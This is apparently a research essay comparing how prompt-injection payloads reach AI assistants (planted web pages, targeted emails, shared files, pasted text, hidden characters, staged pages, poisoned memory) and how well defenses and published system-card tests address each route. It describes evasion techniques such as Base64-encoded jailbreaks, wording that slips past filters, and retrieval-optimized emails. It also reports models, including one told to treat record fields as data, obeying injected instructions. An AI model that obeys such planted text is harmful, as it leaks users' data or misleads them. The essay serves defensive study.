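An emailed payload often has to pass the same retrieval step as a planted one. A full mailbox contains far more text than an assistant will put in its context, so the attacker's message competes with genuine ones. Chang and colleagues addressed this by adding an optimized prefix. Aim Labs used a simpler method for EchoLeak. Ravia notes that guessing what a victim will ask gives a relatively poor retrieval rate, so the team sent one long email with many sections, each introduced as a guide to a different workplace topic. If the search system splits emails into chunks, each section can match a different question. The team didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

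The shared-document attack that Schneier discussed, which the security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated against ChatGPT in 2025, also combines active and passive delivery. The attacker actively delivers the document to the chosen victim's files. Delivery is then passive, because the document stays there until ChatGPT retrieves it, much like a planted web page.

User-driven injections also need a way to reach the user. Microsoft found the prefilled links both on websites, where people came across them, and in emails.

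Proactive agents, which decide when to help without being asked each time, could also weaken the distinction between passive and active delivery. A planted payload would no longer have to wait for a user's question. *Who Is Your Agent Serving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers who control only the text about their own product. They used it to instruct the agent to focus on that product, relate it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer further help with it. The agent did the personalizing, so the seller never saw the user's private information.

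With GPT-5 as the agent and six models playing users, the injected text made users more likely to choose the seller's product in all 18 combinations of user model and test environment. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. These effects are large, but the users were simulated, each had delegated a task to the agent, and the seller's product was always one of three candidates. The experiment therefore measures how a payload influences a decision once the agent has it, not how often an agent searching on its own would find one.

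### A numerical comparison

An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off between planting and sending easier to see. Suppose assistants retrieve a planted page in 1 of every 10,000 queries, and the model obeys the payload 20% of the time. Another attacker sends 100 emails. Of these, 90% pass the filters, the recipients' assistants select 50% of the ones that arrive, and the models again obey 20% of the time. If each success is a different person, the results are:

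Planted page: 1,000,000 queries × 1/10,000 × 0.20 = 20 victims

Emails: 100 emails × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 9 victims

More people fall victim to the page, but the attacker doesn't know in advance who they will be. Someone who makes 50 of those queries has about a 0.1% chance of becoming a victim, compared with 9% for someone who receives one of the emails. An attacker who wants a particular company's documents would do far better with email. The page is more useful for promoting a product to anyone who asks, since it can stay up for years at little extra cost.

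The calculation assumes that getting past the filters has no effect on whether the model follows the injected instructions. The results of LLMail-Inject suggest otherwise, because the model followed undetected payloads much less often than detected ones. If the milder wording needed to pass the filters reduced the rate at which the model follows the instructions from 20% to 5%, the 100 emails would produce about two victims instead of nine.

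## What the delivery route changes for defenders

In early 2023, Bing Chat's filters treated the same text differently depending on how it arrived. Greshake, without access to the system's internals, inferred that a moderation layer checked the user's messages and the chatbot's answers, but not the page open in the browser. If a user typed a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model to break its rules), the chatbot ended the session. Greshake and colleagues found that the model followed the jailbreak if it came from a page. When an answer clearly broke the rules, the filter deleted it partway through, but the model stayed in its new role for later questions.

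Defenders could filter retrieved text as well, but Greshake and colleagues saw problems with this and three other defenses. Developers had trained GPT-4 to resist jailbreaks, but they were fixing them one at a time while people kept finding more. A filter that removes instructions from retrieved text needs a model to recognize them. A capable model might follow the instructions it is supposed to remove, while a simpler one might not understand an encoded payload. A supervising model that never reads the retrieved text avoids this problem and could still notice a scam, but it can't detect a false summary without reading the source. The fourth defense, which the researchers called promising, would look for unusual patterns in the model's internal predictions, but nobody had shown that it would work against attackers trying to evade it.

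Greshake's essay goes further and argues that a perfect filter is impossible, because language models can in principle carry out any computation and no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do. A filter could still stop most of the attacks people actually send, but Greshake answers that attackers will choose the cases it handles badly.

Neither work matches defenses to delivery routes, so most of the checkpoints for each route are inferences from the steps a payload has to go through.

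### Planted content

The operator of a search index can remove a planted payload once for everyone who uses the index. The injections confirmed in Common Crawl were on so few hosts that an index would lose little by dropping those hosts. But an attacker can easily set up a new site, and some of the injections were in job postings and similar material on platforms that a search engine would want to keep.

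Greshake hosted the page for the Bing Chat demonstration on github.io, where GitHub publishes its users' websites, and Microsoft responded by stopping Bing Chat from reading anything on that domain. The demonstration still worked if the user downloaded the page and opened the local copy. The block also shut out every harmless site on github.io. Allowing only approved sites would be much stricter. That could suit a help desk that answers questions from its own manuals, but it would make a general web assistant nearly useless.

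Defenses can also act when the application chooses which documents to retrieve. Chang and colleagues used optimized prefixes to get planted documents retrieved. They tested several defenses and reported that adapted versions of their attack reliably got past them.

Scanning public web pages can find payloads before anyone retrieves them, but only if the scanner and the assistant receive the same page, which they would not have with Greshake's ChatGPT puzzle. Checking the copy that the application has just fetched is more reliable. It adds work to every request, but the same check can also cover emails and shared files.

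### Sent content

Mail systems can inspect a message before any model reads it. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it, if the attack works. But spam filters are good at catching a thousand near-identical messages. A single email written for one person gives them much less evidence, and EchoLeak showed that careful wording can get past an injection classifier too.

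An email also names a sender, and authentication can check whether it came from the domain it names. The application can then give outside mail less influence over what the assistant does. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy written mostly at Microsoft, uses email to explain source labels, which record whether a system's policy trusts the source of a piece of content. Its example system labels external senders untrusted and colleagues trusted. A malicious employee's email would therefore get the trusted label, and so would an email from an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Later copies of the self-spreading email from 2023 would also get it if they came from colleagues' accounts.

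A third option is to limit automatic processing, for example by leaving strangers' emails out of the assistant's searches. This would probably have stopped EchoLeak, but it doesn't help when the assistant's task is to go through the inbox. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI test in which an automated attacker put a malicious email in an inbox, and the browser agent followed its instructions during a routine task.

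Some organizations have to read files from strangers. A recruiter can't ignore unknown applicants, even though a few hide text in their résumés, but can limit the screening model to one tool that records a score. A payload then can't steal anything, though it can still raise the applicant's score.

### Text that users enter

In 2023, Bing Chat's filter applied to pasted payloads but not to planted ones. Greshake got around it by encoding the jailbreak in Base64. A filter on user messages also can't be too strict, since users are supposed to give instructions.

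The application could instead record which text the user pasted and mark it as data, much as Panthi and colleagues did in their experiment. But users sometimes want the model to follow what they paste, such as a setup guide. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a document that includes an instruction to send the completed report to an address. That instruction is only content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The application therefore needs to account for the user's request as well as the text's source.

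Marking text as data also works only if the model doesn't follow instructions in that text. The security company Reco describes a test of Anthropic's model Fable as a sales assistant. The system prompt instructed Fable to treat the contents of record fields as data and to flag any instructions in them. Fable nevertheless followed a note in one record and looked up an unrelated company's deals. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen.

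Prefilled links are easier to handle because the application can show the prompt and wait for the user to press send. Showing users what they are about to submit helps less with a long document or a payload in a foreign language.

### Hidden payloads

To find text hidden from people, an application can render a page or PDF as a person would see it, extract the visible text, and compare that with what the model is about to read. Text that appears only in the model's version is suspicious, though some of it will be legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind users. For this reason, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues define visibility relative to a particular view, including any assistive technology.

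One of the six public attacks they analyze is a good case for this kind of comparison. It used a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The attacker took a legitimate skill from OpenAI's curated collection and used invisible characters to add an instruction to run a command. A user who installed the skill in Claude would have trusted its source and seen nothing wrong with it.

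The payloads in the other five attacks were visible. In one, a public GitHub issue looked like an ordinary bug report, so the user asked the agent to deal with it, and the agent published information from private repositories. In another, a PDF of setup instructions displayed an encoded command, which Claude ran even though it had rejected the same command in plain text. A person would have had to decode the string to notice the danger, so making a payload visible doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it.

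Staged payloads cause a different problem, because a filter that checks each page separately might not rate any single page as dangerous enough to block. In an attack on the coding agent Devin, one web page made the agent share its files on a local server, and a second page made it open that server to the internet.

### Defenses that work after arrival

Once a payload is in the context, the defender can still limit what the model can do, most simply by reducing its privileges. Damianakis and Psounis report a working assumption among practitioners that no model behavior makes an agent safe if it has private data, reads untrusted content, and has a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents data theft, whether the payload came by email or from a web page. But it also makes the assistant less useful and does not prevent false summaries.

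Information-flow control is more selective. The system labels each piece of content by where it came from and restricts which actions untrusted content can influence. For example, an assistant might be allowed to quote a stranger's email but not to take a recipient's address from it. The delivery route still matters because the system needs the correct source to assign the right label.

Labels can also get lost when an assistant saves content to memory. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document about Albert Einstein contained instructions that made the assistant summarize it as requested and then ask whether the summary was helpful. Either answer made the assistant save a malicious instruction to memory. In later conversations, the system may treat that memory as trusted, although it came from an untrusted document. Preventing this requires controlling what the assistant writes to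 memory as well as what it reads.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues also measured how much several defenses interfere with ordinary work. They took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and paired each with an attack. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 attacks without an added defense. The team then used another model to rewrite the attacks so that each had an activation condition, stayed on the user's topic, and changed only the content of an action or answer.

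With no added defense, 7 of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. Only 1 succeeded against CaMeL, which separates planning from the processing of untrusted data and checks tool calls against security policies. Three succeeded against PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected instructions. But the agent completed 36 of the user's 40 tasks with PromptArmor and only 11 with CaMeL. The difference in successful attacks could easily be due to chance, but the difference in completed tasks is much too large to be.

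Another defense is to have the model ask the user before taking consequential actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a policy that specifies when the model must ask for approval. In deliberately confusing workplace tasks, the policy reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests measured the models' own mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about injections. An attacker can also change just one detail of an action the user requested, such as the account number in a payment. The user then has to notice the wrong number, and Greshake and colleagues doubted that people would watch every step that closely.

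Anthropic uses probes to check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier in Claude Code to block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both, but this is true only of attacks that need a dangerous tool call. A payload that only distorts an answer just has to get past the probes.

### How developers report their tests

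Recent system cards provide little evidence about whether one delivery route is more dangerous than another. Anthropic divides its results by what the agent is doing: coding, tool use, computer use or browser use. An agent with tools could find a payload in either an email or a web page.

The differences between categories can still be useful. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and no tool-use cases, or 1.0% overall. These rates depend heavily on the set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test. Anthropic's September card reports 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added.

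The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a strong result against planted content, although it applies to Anthropic's own software. For its September browser tests, Anthropic reused attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7 and found that they still succeed against newer models without additional safeguards.

Attackers who can practice on the exact test scenarios do much better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded without the probes and 12.80% with them. But the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36, so the probes would slow a persistent attacker more than stop one. All the successes without the probes came from requests that a cybersecurity classifier had passed to an older model,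 Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the classifier had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection.

OpenAI used to publish separate scores for "Connectors", which link the model to outside services, and for "Search and Function-Calling". According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on function calling. OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them.

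It now gives one score for all indirect injections, which rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as possible routes for such injections. A single average can't show whether the remaining failures are concentrated in one route. Astra's failure rate on Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5% over 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for Sol, so the remaining risk also looks much larger when an attacker can keep trying.

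### Whether delivery is a useful way to classify attacks

Damianakis and Psounis classify injections by construction in PIAtlas, their October 2026 taxonomy, and deliberately leave out delivery. Construction means which of six parts of the text the attacker changes to make the model comply, for example by faking the text's apparent source or adding a reason to obey. They argue that an attacker can move an injection from a web page to an email without changing its construction. On this view, payloads in tool descriptions or an agent's memory are familiar attacks in new places, and a list of channels would keep growing without explaining why models obey.

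But they also concede that attacks often work because of how they are delivered. None of the 13 publicly disclosed incidents they analyzed needed more than three of their six classes. In many, the decisive trick was the delivery method, such as a hidden comment or an image that carried data out.

The November 2026 taxonomy by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues includes a distinction only if no other dimension fully expresses it and it materially changes what defenses can do. Nine distinctions meet both criteria, including the source label, visibility, and fragmentation (whether the attack is split across several inputs). Passive versus active delivery is not one of the nine. A planted web page and a stranger's email can both carry the untrusted label, and an information-flow defense can then treat them alike.

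Applying the taxonomy to nine benchmarks reveals gaps in their coverage. Each dimension has two categories, so each of the 36 pairs of dimensions has four combinations, for 144 in total. The benchmarks covered 125 of these and missed 19, or about 13%. Of the 19 missing combinations, 15 were among the 36 that pair two less usual properties. A defense can therefore do well on all nine benchmarks without being tested on some combinations. The taxonomy doesn't distinguish passive from active delivery, so the 13% doesn't include gaps in how the benchmarks cover those two routes. Even source labels are often missing. Neither AgentDojo nor the benchmark based on Gray Swan's public competition specifies whether the system trusts the source of the injected text.

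The best argument for the older distinction is that it shows where a defender can stop a payload before the model reads it. A mail server can reject an email and a search engine can drop a planted web page, but neither handles the other kind of payload. Delivery therefore arguably meets the criteria that Chang, Nikolić and colleagues set for a dimension, which include where a defense has to intervene. They may have left it out because they classify the complete input to a session, and by then the payload has already passed those checkpoints. They do allow for new dimensions that meet their criteria.

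The delivery route also affects how a payload is constructed, more than PIAtlas's separation of the two suggests. Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in 69% of a sample of attack templates from the LLMail-Inject competition, where attackers faced working email defenses, compared with 5% of templates from other benchmarks. The two groups differ in other ways, but attackers had a reason to disguise their text when a filter was checking it. An attacker who switches channels may therefore have to rewrite the payload. For example, a payload moved from an email to a web page may no longer need wording that gets past a mail filter, but will probably need added text that gets the page retrieved.
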